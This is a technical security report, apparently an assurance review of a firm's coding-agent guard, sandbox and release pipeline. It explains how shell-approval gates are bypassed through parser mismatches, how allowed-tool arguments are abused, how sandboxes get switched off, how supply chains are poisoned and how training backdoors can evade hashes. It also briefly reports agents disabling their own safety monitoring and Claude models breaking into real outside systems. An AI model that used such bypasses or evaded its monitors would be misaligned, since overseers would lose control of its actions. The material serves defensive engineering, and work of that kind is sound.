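*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes a similar problem with Janus, a sandbox that intercepted system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. Janus kept its own record of the type of each numbered connection a program had. Its programmers overlooked a call that reassigns the numbers, so a program could use a type of connection that the policy forbade. They knew Unix well and several other people read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to ask the kernel instead of keeping a separate record.

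File names caused the same problem. Janus at first used its own code to work out which file a name referred to, and got some cases wrong. Later versions called the kernel's routine instead, which also shortened Janus's policy-enforcement code by several hundred lines. Garfinkel advises builders of such tools never to copy the operating system's records or code if they can query the system instead.

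A correct reading can also go out of date. After Janus approves a file name, another program might make that name point to a different file before the kernel opens it. Garfinkel works through three attempts to prevent this by forbidding certain link operations, and each leaves a gap. Refusals can also do harm. Many programs that ask to give up privileges don't check whether the request succeeded, so if a monitor refuses it, they keep running with more rights than their designers intended.

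Shell commands are harder for a gate to check than the system calls Janus filtered. A system call reaches the kernel with its arguments already separated, but a shell still has to split the command string, fill in variables and replace patterns with the names of existing files that match. A parser that has only the string can't always determine what the command will do.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) explains why there is no general way to prove that two parsers agree. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and ranks languages by the computing power needed to recognise them. The simplest can be recognised with a fixed amount of memory. The next class, the deterministic context-free languages, also allows nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. For these two classes, a general procedure can decide whether two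 grammars describe the same language. For more complex languages, no procedure can decide this for every pair of grammars.

This result doesn't rule out proving that two particular parsers agree, and one counterexample is enough to prove that they don't. But a firm whose gate and shell share a complicated language can't count on an automatic proof, and testing will never cover every input. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues recommend defining a small, safe subset of the language, writing a parser for that and rejecting everything else. This conflicts with the old Internet engineering rule to be liberal in what one accepts, which helps programs work together but lets their parsers diverge.

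Momot and colleagues estimated that such discipline in handling inputs would have prevented 35 of 47 security flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They classified the flaws themselves, so the estimate may be generous.

### Where gates and shells disagree

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell command approval in coding agents. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 concern ten better-known agents. The count doesn't show that OpenClaw is the least safe, because a product gets more advisories if more people examine it and its maintainers publish the findings. But the 58 alone average more than three a month, too many for a firm to assume that its own gate has no such flaw.

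Li ran a testing tool, also called ParseGap, on eight agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. All eight pass the approved string to a shell. For each test command, the tool gets a verdict from the product's unmodified checker, then runs the same string in an ordinary shell inside an isolated container and records which programs start and which files change. It counts a violation only if the checker allowed the command and the recorded effects broke the policy, so strings that look dangerous but do nothing don't affect the rates.

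Li distinguishes three places where a gate's approval can diverge from what happens:

- **The parse:** the checker and the shell disagree about where a command begins or ends, or which words it contains.
- **The meaning of a tool's arguments:** they agree on the words, but an approved tool does something forbidden because of its arguments, the variables set for it or where its output goes.
- **Confinement:** the approved command runs with less protection than the user configured, and does something the configured sandbox would have stopped.

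The tests turned up 17 separate causes, a few of which fall outside these categories:

| Kind of fault | Causes |
|---|---|
| The checker parsed the command differently from the shell | 7 |
| The checker overlooked a tool's arguments, variables or output file | 5 |
| The sandbox went off, or a classifier of dangerous commands had gaps | 2 |
| The product allowed too much by default | 2 |
| A user's rule overrode a check that had correctly raised an alarm | 1 |

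One of the parsing faults was in an open-source library that several products use. The fault hid a second command from the checkers of both Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, so rules that explicitly forbade that command had no effect. Two gates built on the same library therefore aren't independent checks, even if they come from different companies. The eight checkers' approval rates ranged from 1.5% to 55.8% on 405 commands that combined pieces of shell grammar to do something forbidden.

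Better parsing wouldn't have caught unsafe arguments to allowed tools. Li assembled 55 cases entirely from inspection tools that the policy allowed, such as programs for displaying or sorting text. The cases used these tools' documented features for writing files or starting other programs. All eight checkers approved some of the cases. The strictest approved nine, the next strictest 20, and the other six between 39 and 47. The checker that approved 20 did so despite having hand-written guards for 15 particular programs.

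Lists of forbidden forms tend to fail like this. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% didn't fully block the intended operations.

The confinement fault matters most for claim B. In read-only mode, Codex CLI's sandbox on its own prevented lasting file changes in all 55 tool cases. But when a command matched the user's allow rules, Codex ran it without the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases then made lasting changes. So a user who approved a few harmless-looking inspection tools in advance had less protection than one who approved none.

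To see whether these faults matter in use, Li had two frontier models operate all eight products. Each of the 16 combinations produced at least one forbidden effect, although in two of them the product's default settings allowed it. In trials where the user had configured restrictions, 56 of 66 attempts succeeded. Of the ten that failed, the gates stopped four, and in the other six the model never issued the command. Li asked the models directly to run the commands, so the trials show that the gates would have let an attack through but don't measure how often attackers manage to mislead a model. Li reported the flaws to the suppliers on 22 November 2026, and the results describe versions from that month.

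### Parsing once and running the approved plan

Li's repair, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It works in four steps:

1. **Parse the command once.** ShellPlan accepts a strict subset of the shell language and translates the string into a plan that lists the programs to run, their arguments and the files to open. It holds back anything outside the subset.
2. **Check the arguments against permitted forms.** For 20 common tools, a specification lists the options each may take and how many file names. ShellPlan checks the arguments again after filling in variables and file patterns, since these can change them.
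3. **Run the plan directly.** ShellPlan asks the kernel to start each program with the arguments it has just checked. No shell receives the original string.
4. **Leave the sandbox alone.** An approval never changes the operating system's limits.

Much of ShellPlan's protection comes from the argument check. An earlier prototype without it still approved 32 of the 55 tool cases. ShellPlan also inspects a version-control repository's settings before running the tool that reads them, because those settings can start other programs. It checks an output file again at the moment of opening it, to guard against the races that Garfinkel described.

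Li proves that no part of a refused command runs, and that an approved command starts only programs from its plan, apart from a few fixed checks that ShellPlan makes. A second theorem limits which files an approved command can write, but it holds only if every program in the plan has a specification and follows it.

In static tests, ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 attack cases. Most of those came from templates and mutations, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Li then compared four arrangements on complete tasks, using ten models, nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. The AI judge was a language model, called over the network, that decided on each command:

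| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.1 milliseconds |
| AI judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

ShellPlan was several thousand times faster than the judge and stopped more attacks, but the models completed 13 fewer harmless tasks under it. Twelve of those 13 came from tasks that deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support. On the other harmless tasks, the models completed 49 of 60 under ShellPlan and 50 under the judge. The models' skill also mattered. Under ShellPlan, the six frontier models finished 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, often by rewriting a held command, while the four smaller models finished 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate.

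The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 90 runs are nine tasks that Li repeated with ten models. If the runs were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 3%, but the upper bound is 28% if each task counts as one test. A later test with 25 tasks also recorded no successes in 250 runs. The stronger reason to prefer ShellPlan to a judge is that someone can find and correct the faulty rule when ShellPlan makes a mistake.

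Replays of real agents' work give a better idea of how often ShellPlan would interrupt everyday use. On one set of 48 recorded sessions, it approved 343 of 456 steps that only read files. On another set of 12, it approved none of 108 such steps, because that agent began every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Changing folder and one unlisted text tool caused about 90% of all the refusals, so supporting both would remove most of them. Until then, someone has to approve or reject the held commands. Chen and Lin cite a finding that people approve 93% of such requests, so a gate that requires approval too often may add little protection.

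### What the repair still trusts

ShellPlan takes the shell's parser out of the path, but the gate still relies on several other things:

- **The installed tools.** Li assumes that each of the 20 does what its specification says. A check of 1,213 options found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value, but an earlier round had found nine.
- **The machine's settings.** Programs, variables and configuration from outside the project folder must be sound.
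- **ShellPlan's own code.** Reviews of two earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security. A third review found a remaining gap in how ShellPlan recognises repository settings.
- **Programs without a specification.** A policy may allow these, but the theorem about files doesn't cover them.
- **The product around it.** Every command has to pass through ShellPlan.

The last assumption failed in practice. When Li connected ShellPlan to Codex CLI, ShellPlan held back all five attacks that had succeeded against Codex CLI alone. But Codex itself ran code from an untrusted repository during startup, outside the sandbox and before the model proposed anything. That code never reached the gate, so Anderson's second condition wasn't met.

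A different design avoids the shell language almost entirely. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that judges typed actions, each consisting of an operation, the files it affects and the program's identity. The main model can propose actions in that form directly. In tests on 65 scripts, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts ran. The same person wrote the gate and the test cases.

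Most of today's agents write shell commands, though, so Jing's system needs a separate parser to translate those into typed actions. This parser belongs to the trusted base. One of its faults turned a command with broken syntax into an action with no files attached. The gate then had nothing to refuse, so it allowed the command. Jing changed the parser to report an error for broken syntax, which leads to a refusal.

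### What this means for claim B

The firm's agent runs the project's tests, and test code can write to any file that its account can reach. No list of permitted arguments can prevent this, because the same arguments start a test run whatever the test code does. In Li's replays, a policy that permitted a common test program approved 44 commands that did more than read, all of them test runs. Claim B therefore has to rest on the sandbox, whether or not the firm adopts ShellPlan.

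The firm can still use a gate as a second layer, as long as the two layers fail independently. Suppose the gate wrongly approves four of the month's 200 stray commands (2%), and the sandbox fails to stop one stray write in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a stray write succeeds about 0.004 times a month, or roughly once in 20 years. If approval switches the sandbox off, all four succeed every month because nothing else stops them.

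Installing a better gate can create the same problem. In Li's trial with Codex, ShellPlan ran its commands under an account with few rights but outside Codex's sandbox. If the firm copied that arrangement, it would need to add a sandbox around ShellPlan, or claim B would lose the layer it depends on.

The firm also has to decide what to do about files inside the project that can make other programs act outside it. Garfinkel warned about such indirect paths, in which a confined program causes an unconfined one to act for it. For example, an agent might change a repository setting, and a programmer's version-control tool, running without a sandbox, might later apply it. Claim B covers changes made "through other processes", so the safest course is to make those settings read-only for the agent. In Li's tests, both ShellPlan and Codex's sandbox protected all eight such targets, even in the mode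 that allows other writes to the project.

A reviewer can check the gate and its connection to the sandbox as follows:

1. Trace an approved command from the verdict to the kernel. If any program on the way passes a string to a shell, there are two readings to compare.
2. Try the same harmless write outside the project folder by every route to approval, including a standing rule, a person and an automatic reviewer. The sandbox should block it each time. For claim B, this is the most important test.
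3. Run the gate and the shell on the same commands in a disposable container, and compare each verdict with the files that changed and the programs that started. The count should include only commands that really do something forbidden, alongside ordinary commands that the gate ought to allow. The 3/n rule gives the number of forbidden commands needed.
4. Read the manual of every tool on the allowlist for features that write files, start programs or load settings. The gate should permit listed forms and hold back the rest.
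5. Add incomplete and malformed commands to the crash tests of the gate. None of them should run.
6. Run the rule-by-rule check of the gate's test suite. Jing's tests caught 46 of 50 deliberate changes to the gate, and three of the four they missed revealed cases that nobody had thought to include.
7. Make sure that the agent's commands can't write to the gate's log. One of Jing's test scripts erased 47 earlier records, and the program that kept the log started a new one and carried on.
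8. Repeat the tests after any update to the gate, its parsing library, the shell or an allowed tool, since a new option can turn a harmless program into one that writes files.

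## Checking build, release and configuration

Every test so far applies to particular files running with particular settings. A guard that passes in March may not be the one running in April, even if nobody has edited a line of its code. At least six kinds of change can remove or replace it:

| What changes | How the firm can lose its guard | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency | A new version of a package skips or alters the check | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
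| The build server | It ships a program that doesn't match the reviewed source | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
| A routing rule | Requests take a path without a working guard | Anthropic's 2025 routing error |
| A flag | It switches the check off for some of the traffic | Anthropic's missing bioweapon classifiers |
| A prompt | An edit changes what the model treats as forbidden | Grok's instructions, 2025 |
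| A model update | The old threshold or classifier doesn't fit the new model | Shown mainly in simulations |

### Reproducible builds, in-toto and SLSA

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and settings, gets a bit-identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the firm's action gate and compare hashes. A mismatch means the two builds differed somewhere, possibly because of tampering. Wheeler's compiler test relied on the same comparison. In both cases, the comparison can fail for mundane reasons, such as a folder name stored in the output.

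The in-toto framework, published in 2019, covers a whole release, not only the build. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, such as review, build, test and packaging, and names who may carry out each. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Before installing the result, the firm checks the signatures and confirms that the files leaving each step are the ones that entered the next. If someone swaps the compiled gate between testing and packaging, the hashes won't match.

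A build record describes how a file was built, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well that record is protected against forgery. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and signed records like this are called supply-chain attestations. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, so a malicious build script can't forge the record.

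Build provenance attestations establish who built a file and from what source, but not whether that source is any good. They help a firm only if it checks them.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

Many firms run LiteLLM as a gateway between their programs and the models they use, and some attach their guardrails to it. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, using different methods.

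The March attack came through a security scanner, Trivy, which LiteLLM's release pipeline used to look for vulnerabilities. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline installed the newest version of the scanner without checking a hash, and so picked up a malicious one. The official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, traces the attack to an access token that the scanner exposed. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get packages. Both versions searched the user's machine for passwords and keys and sent out any they found.

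LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say PyPI quarantined the packages after 40 minutes and they were gone by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. LiteLLM uses the later time when advising people whether to check their machines, which is safer.

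LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and began signing its Docker images. In October the new pipeline produced the malicious release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

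On 10 October an attacker used that key and found a token on the platform that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave control of every repository, and the attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's rights to switch them off.

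The last barrier was release approval, which normally had to come from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the team had relaxed the rule to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the stolen tokens to do both. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token was enough to remove the original rule anyway, so the relaxation was not solely to blame.

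According to LiteLLM's own summary, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October. The version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters and in the Docker registries for almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

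Cesarano and Monperrus describe the early-2026 compromise as a case of a legitimate pipeline putting valid signatures on malicious output. That doesn't fit LiteLLM's account of March, but it is an accurate description of October. The difference matters to a firm that is choosing its defenses:

| What the firm does | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pins an exact earlier version | Safe | Safe |
| Installs the Docker image labelled "latest" | Safe | Gets the malicious image |
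| Accepts only files the pipeline has signed | Safe, if the project signs its packages | Gets the malicious version |
| Rebuilds from the official source and compares | Detects it | Should detect it |
| Waits two days before installing any new release | Safe | Safe |

The second row follows from *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), which reports that several labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious images. These labels move to each new release, so they don't pin an image, even if the name includes "stable". The firm should name the image by its hash.

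Rebuilding takes the most work, though someone else can do it. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source and found no differences. If an independent party did this for each release before users installed it, it would catch a direct upload or a pipeline that had fetched its code from somewhere else. Waiting two days before installing a release takes much less work and would have been enough both times, but it also delays urgent security fixes, so someone must be able to make exceptions.

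Nobody has reported that the malware in either case interfered with a guard. But code running inside a gateway can skip the call to the guard model, and stolen credentials may let someone change the guard's settings later. A gateway in the path of requests therefore belongs to the trusted base for claim A, along with its release pipeline. Whether it belongs there for claim B depends on the account it runs under and what else is on the machine.

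A sound release can still run on a badly configured server. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

### Why a hash says little about training

If the hash of the guard model the firm downloads matches the one the developer published, the firm knows it has the developer's file. If the file comes with a signed record, the firm also knows which training cluster produced it. Neither check can detect a backdoor planted during training.

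Rebuilding the action gate could settle a similar doubt, but retraining can't settle it for weights, because two honest training runs give different results. Chips add numbers in varying order, and the rounding differences accumulate over millions of training steps. A different hash from a second run therefore proves nothing, and an attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a valid chain of signatures. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, SLSA and in-toto only shift the need for trust from the file to whoever signs for it.

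They suggest narrowing the gap by splitting the work. Cleaning the training data, converting file formats and quantizing can all be deterministic, so a second team can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training itself must then be taken on trust. If the firm quantizes its own guard, for instance, it can repeat that step on another machine and rule out tampering there. They also mention checking whether a repeated run gives statistically similar weights, and using hardware attestation to verify the process, but say that neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

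The hash is still worth checking because the firm's test results apply only to the exact file it tested. If the firm has measured a miss rate of 4% on about 1,300 forbidden requests, nobody can tell without the hash whether that figure applies to the file on the server.

A model file may also contain executable code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2024 discovery of about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. The firm left the guard's weights outside the base of claim B because weights can't write files. That reasoning holds only if the file format can't contain executable code, or if the inference engine's account can't reach the sandbox's settings.

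### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A prompt is plain text, and a company may let people edit it with less review than it requires for code. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had to explain two faulty changes in 2025.

In May of that year, Grok began raising a contested political subject in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review of prompt edits and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

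In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot's model, and said the model was not the cause. The update was live for 16 hours. Outdated code made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. One of the instructions xAI singled out was to reflect a post's tone.

xAI said the May change was unauthorised, so tighter control over who can edit the prompt might have stopped it. It didn't describe the July update as unauthorised, and a reviewer who read the instruction about tone might have seen nothing wrong with it. Running the new version on a few hundred hostile posts would have been a better check. Both explanations come from the company at fault, and outsiders can't confirm them. Publishing the prompts helps a little, but readers can't tell whether the servers use the published text.

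Grok's prompts instructed a main model, but the firm's guard model also has a prompt, which is its policy text. That text should go through the same review, tests and release process as the gate's code.

### Safeguards missing on one route

Companies often offer one model through several products, whose safeguards may differ. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of all answers in October were wrong or out of date, as were about a third of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

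If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's remark still matters because a supplier's safeguards may not come with its developer interface. A firm that builds on such an interface should ask which safeguards it includes. It should also test its guard through the products its programmers use, since a good result with one product may not hold for the others.

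*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's security exercises. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public repository. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Working isolation would still have kept the same behavior inside the exercise.

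A test from inside the sandbox can find this kind of fault before the agent starts. For claim B, the program that starts the sandbox can first try to write a harmless marker file just outside the project folder. If the write succeeds, the program raises an alarm and doesn't start the agent. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it can run every time and catch even recent mistakes. It would miss a folder elsewhere on the disk that somebody had added to the writable list, so a second check should compare that list with the approved one.

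In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents' actions violated Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the check. A programmer could innocently give the firm's coding agent a similar opportunity by asking it to tidy the repository that holds the guard's settings. The agent's account should have no right to approve or release changes to those settings.

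### Model updates and drifting classifiers

Some guards use a small classifier that reaches its verdict from an embedding instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Updating the language model changes these numbers, so the classifier's verdicts may no longer be reliable.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained simple classifiers to spot toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, then disturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments without changing the classifiers. They measured the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. It was 85% to 90% before the disturbance. A disturbance that they call 1% lowered it by less than five percentage points, but one of slightly over 2% lowered it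 to about 50%. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%.

The finding sounds alarming, but the disturbance was much bigger than 2%. Each embedding has a length of 1 and consists of 896 numbers. In the main kind of simulation, the researchers added random noise of typical size 0.02 to every one of those numbers. The total length of the noise is then about

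0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

which is 60% of the length of the embedding itself, and turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper gives about one degree. By the same formula, the "1%" disturbance is really about 30%.

The result for another kind of drift is hard to explain. Here the researchers added the same vector, σv, to every embedding. With classifier weights w and a constant b, the new score is

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ(w·v)

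so every score moves by the same amount. The ranking of toxic and harmless comments should then stay almost the same, apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that this drift did about as much damage as the others.

The study tested no real model update and lists the size of the drift in real updates as an open question, so it doesn't show that a minor update will ruin a classifier. But it gives a good reason not to rely on average confidence as a warning, because a broken classifier can remain confident. Its recommendation to treat such a classifier as tied to one version of the model is sensible even if the 2% figure is wrong.

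The firm's guard reads text with its own weights, so its verdicts don't change when the firm replaces the main model. The firm then only has to repeat the checks that both models read the same text. If the firm added a probe that reads the main model's internal activations, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, every update of the main model would also change the guard.

### Releasing the parts together

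A threshold of 0.4 makes sense only for the weights and policy text on which the firm chose it. Cesarano and Monperrus call such a dependence a behavioral coupling, and note that no package manager tracks it. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one exact base model, has the same kind of dependence. If the base changes, the combination may behave unpredictably, but the version numbers won't show the mismatch.

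Suppose the firm has used three versions each of the main model, the guard's weights, the policy text and the threshold this year. These can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways, of which the firm has perhaps tested three. Untested combinations are especially likely during an emergency, when someone restores last month's weights but not last month's threshold.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose something like the lockfiles that package managers use, but for the whole assembly. For the firm, this would be one short file that lists the hashes of both models, their tokenizers and templates, the policy text, the threshold, the engine version, the routing rules and every flag that can disable a check. The firm would test, approve, install and roll back the file as a unit, and a server would refuse to start if anything on it didn't match the file.

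The stack should also record the hash of this file with each verdict. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a team whose system gets worse during two weeks in which three separate parts change. Without version records for each answer, the team can't tell which change was responsible. Such records let the firm sort its misses by release and see which release they start in.

A rented model doesn't fit this scheme, because the firm can't undo the provider's changes. The firm can ask for a contract that keeps the version fixed, or run its regression tests every day and treat any unexplained change in the results as a new release. For the guard itself, downloading the weights is simpler.

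### Sending test requests down every route

The firm already sends known forbidden requests to each server, but a route also depends on how the programmer connects and which kind of account they use. If programmers can reach the agent from a terminal, a text editor or a developer interface, with two kinds of account and four servers, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 routes. The bioweapon classifiers were missing for certain types of traffic, and testing each server without testing each route could miss a similar gap.

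Sending one test request per route every six hours adds about 2,900 requests a month, or 3% more traffic. If the text-editor route lost its guard while carrying a tenth of the 1,000 forbidden requests, about 0.14 forbidden requests would arrive on it each hour. The firm would therefore expect to miss fewer than one before the next test, compared with ten during the three-day gap in the earlier calculation.

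Four details determine whether these tests mean anything:

- **The guard has to do the blocking.** If the main model refuses the test request itself, the programmer sees a refusal either way, and the guard could be missing for months. The test should look for the guard's own verdict.
- **The test account must be an ordinary one.** An account with exemptions, or one that the routing rules treat specially, tests a path that nobody else uses.
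- **The alarm needs its own log.** Anthropic's switch turned off the logging along with the classifiers, so a missing result should raise an alarm too.
- **The list of routes should come from network records.** Documentation tends to leave out the plug-in that someone added last week. A safer rule is that a new route carries no traffic until a test request has been blocked on it.

### Measuring changed decisions between releases

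Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for comparing one release with the next:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is a release's decision on request x, such as allow or block, and D is the share of requests on which the two releases' decisions differ. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a fixed set of requests, which can also be used to estimate D, and on a fresh set that reflects changes in what users send. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trials.

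For a guard, D needs to be split by type of request and by direction of change. Suppose a new release of the firm's guard lets through 20 forbidden test requests that the old one blocked, and blocks five that the old one let through. D is 2.5% on the 1,000 forbidden requests, but the same 25 changes are only 0.025% of all 100,000 requests in a month, which would look negligible. Yet the misses have risen from 40 to 55, which exceeds the limit of 50 in claim A.

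The direction of the changes also helps to tell a real decline from noise. If changes in both directions were equally likely, 20 or more of 25 would go the wrong way only about once in 500 releases. At least 15 would do so about one time in five, so a split of 15 to ten could easily be noise. The firm should still read all the changed cases, because even if equal numbers go each way, the new misses may all be of one kind, which an attacker could exploit.

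Abbas and colleagues point out that D does not capture changes in an answer's content if the type of decision stays the same. This hardly matters for claim A, which covers only the decision to block or pass. A more serious gap is that D can be zero while scores move towards the threshold, so the firm should compare scores here too, as in its test against the reference version.

LiteLLM's incident log describes versions released in July 2026 that moved certain system messages to another part of the request. The answers stayed correct and no error message would have revealed the change, but most of a provider's stored copies of earlier text became unusable, and some customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. The problem took six days to fix. A similar change could move the guard's policy text, and the damage would show only in the guard's verdicts.

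### Deciding what happens when the guard is down

If the guard model stops answering, the stack can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them. Programmers may make this choice without realizing it, for example by writing code that waits two seconds for a verdict and then lets the request through.

Suppose the guard is down for 0.5% of the month, or 3.6 hours. A third option is a smaller backup guard, here with an invented miss rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

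| During the 3.6 hours | Forbidden requests that pass | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 495 |
| Backup guard | 0.75 | 25 |

If the guard misses 40 forbidden requests in a normal month, failing open raises the total to about 45, and claim A still holds. On ordinary traffic, refusing almost 500 legitimate requests to stop five forbidden ones may not seem worthwhile.

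The calculation assumes that outages are independent of the requests. But a guard often fails because it is overloaded, and anyone who can send requests can add to the load. Abbas and colleagues note that a system close to its limits may disable a verifier or shorten the text that it checks. If the stack fails open, a programmer who can overload the guard can get any request through, so the firm would have to limit claim A explicitly to people who don't try to overload it. The backup guard is the best of the three choices on these figures, but it becomes part of the trusted base and needs its own tests and enough spare capacity to take over suddenly.

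Failing closed also helps because people complain when their requests are blocked. Three faults in LiteLLM's log from February 2026 rejected users' requests, and each lasted about three hours. The silent fault in July lasted six days. There is an exception, a fault that caused connection errors and also lasted about six days. Still, a firm whose guard fails open may get no complaints, because the programmers see only that their requests work.

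Such a trade isn't acceptable under Claim B, because a single stray write makes the claim false. The command therefore must not run if the sandbox doesn't start.

Settings files also need a rule for handling errors. In January 2026 someone added a badly formed entry to LiteLLM's list of model prices, and LiteLLM silently fell back to an older copy for about 20 minutes. That is reasonable for prices, but if the firm's stack did the same with its policy text or its list of writable folders, it might enforce rules that the firm had withdrawn. The stack could keep using the last approved copy for a short, fixed time, but only if it also raised an alarm.

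The firm can test all of this by deliberately causing faults in a copy of the stack. It stops the guard, slows the guard down, cuts its replies short and corrupts its policy file. After each fault, it sends a request known to be forbidden down every route.

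## Making the trusted base smaller and proving which guard ran

Claim B depends on a sandbox whose kernel also runs the agent's commands. A narrower boundary, or a proof about the code that enforces it, can shrink the trusted base for this claim. Claim A depends on every server running the guard that the firm tested. To check this, the firm can have hardware sign a record of which guard ran, or ask whoever runs the guard for a cryptographic proof of the guard's computation.

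### Holding back effects at the edge of a virtual machine

*Kairos* describes a monitor for agents that run in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The machine's only channels out are to the project folder, the network and the person who set the task, and the monitor watches all three from outside. A file write looks the same there whether it came from a tool call or a script the agent wrote. The monitor doesn't read shell commands at all, whereas ShellPlan reduces the readings of each command from two to one.

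An ordinary monitor has to allow or refuse each effect immediately, which is hard when a legitimate step and the start of an attack look alike. Suppose an agent follows a stranger's guide to setting up a repository, and the guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs at every commit. Refusing all hooks would break many legitimate setups. The monitor can instead defer the write by putting the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent sees. When the agent makes a commit, the hook tries to send out a private key, and the monitor refuses that request. The hook is then easy to reject, and it never reached the real folder.

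A short policy decides most cases. The monitor refuses an effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that control it, such as a web address, came from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to its destination. Everything else goes to an "oracle", which can be a person or a separate language model. If the agent doesn't need the real answer to a deferred request, it continues with a stand-in reply. If it does, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

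The design gives three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

These hold even if the agent is hostile and the oracle is always wrong, but they don't make the monitor release the right effects. They are enough for claim B. If the project folder is the only one the virtual machine can reach, no decision by the oracle can put a file anywhere else, so the oracle is outside the trusted base. It would be inside the base for a stricter claim, such as that the agent never plants a harmful hook for a programmer's own tools to run later.

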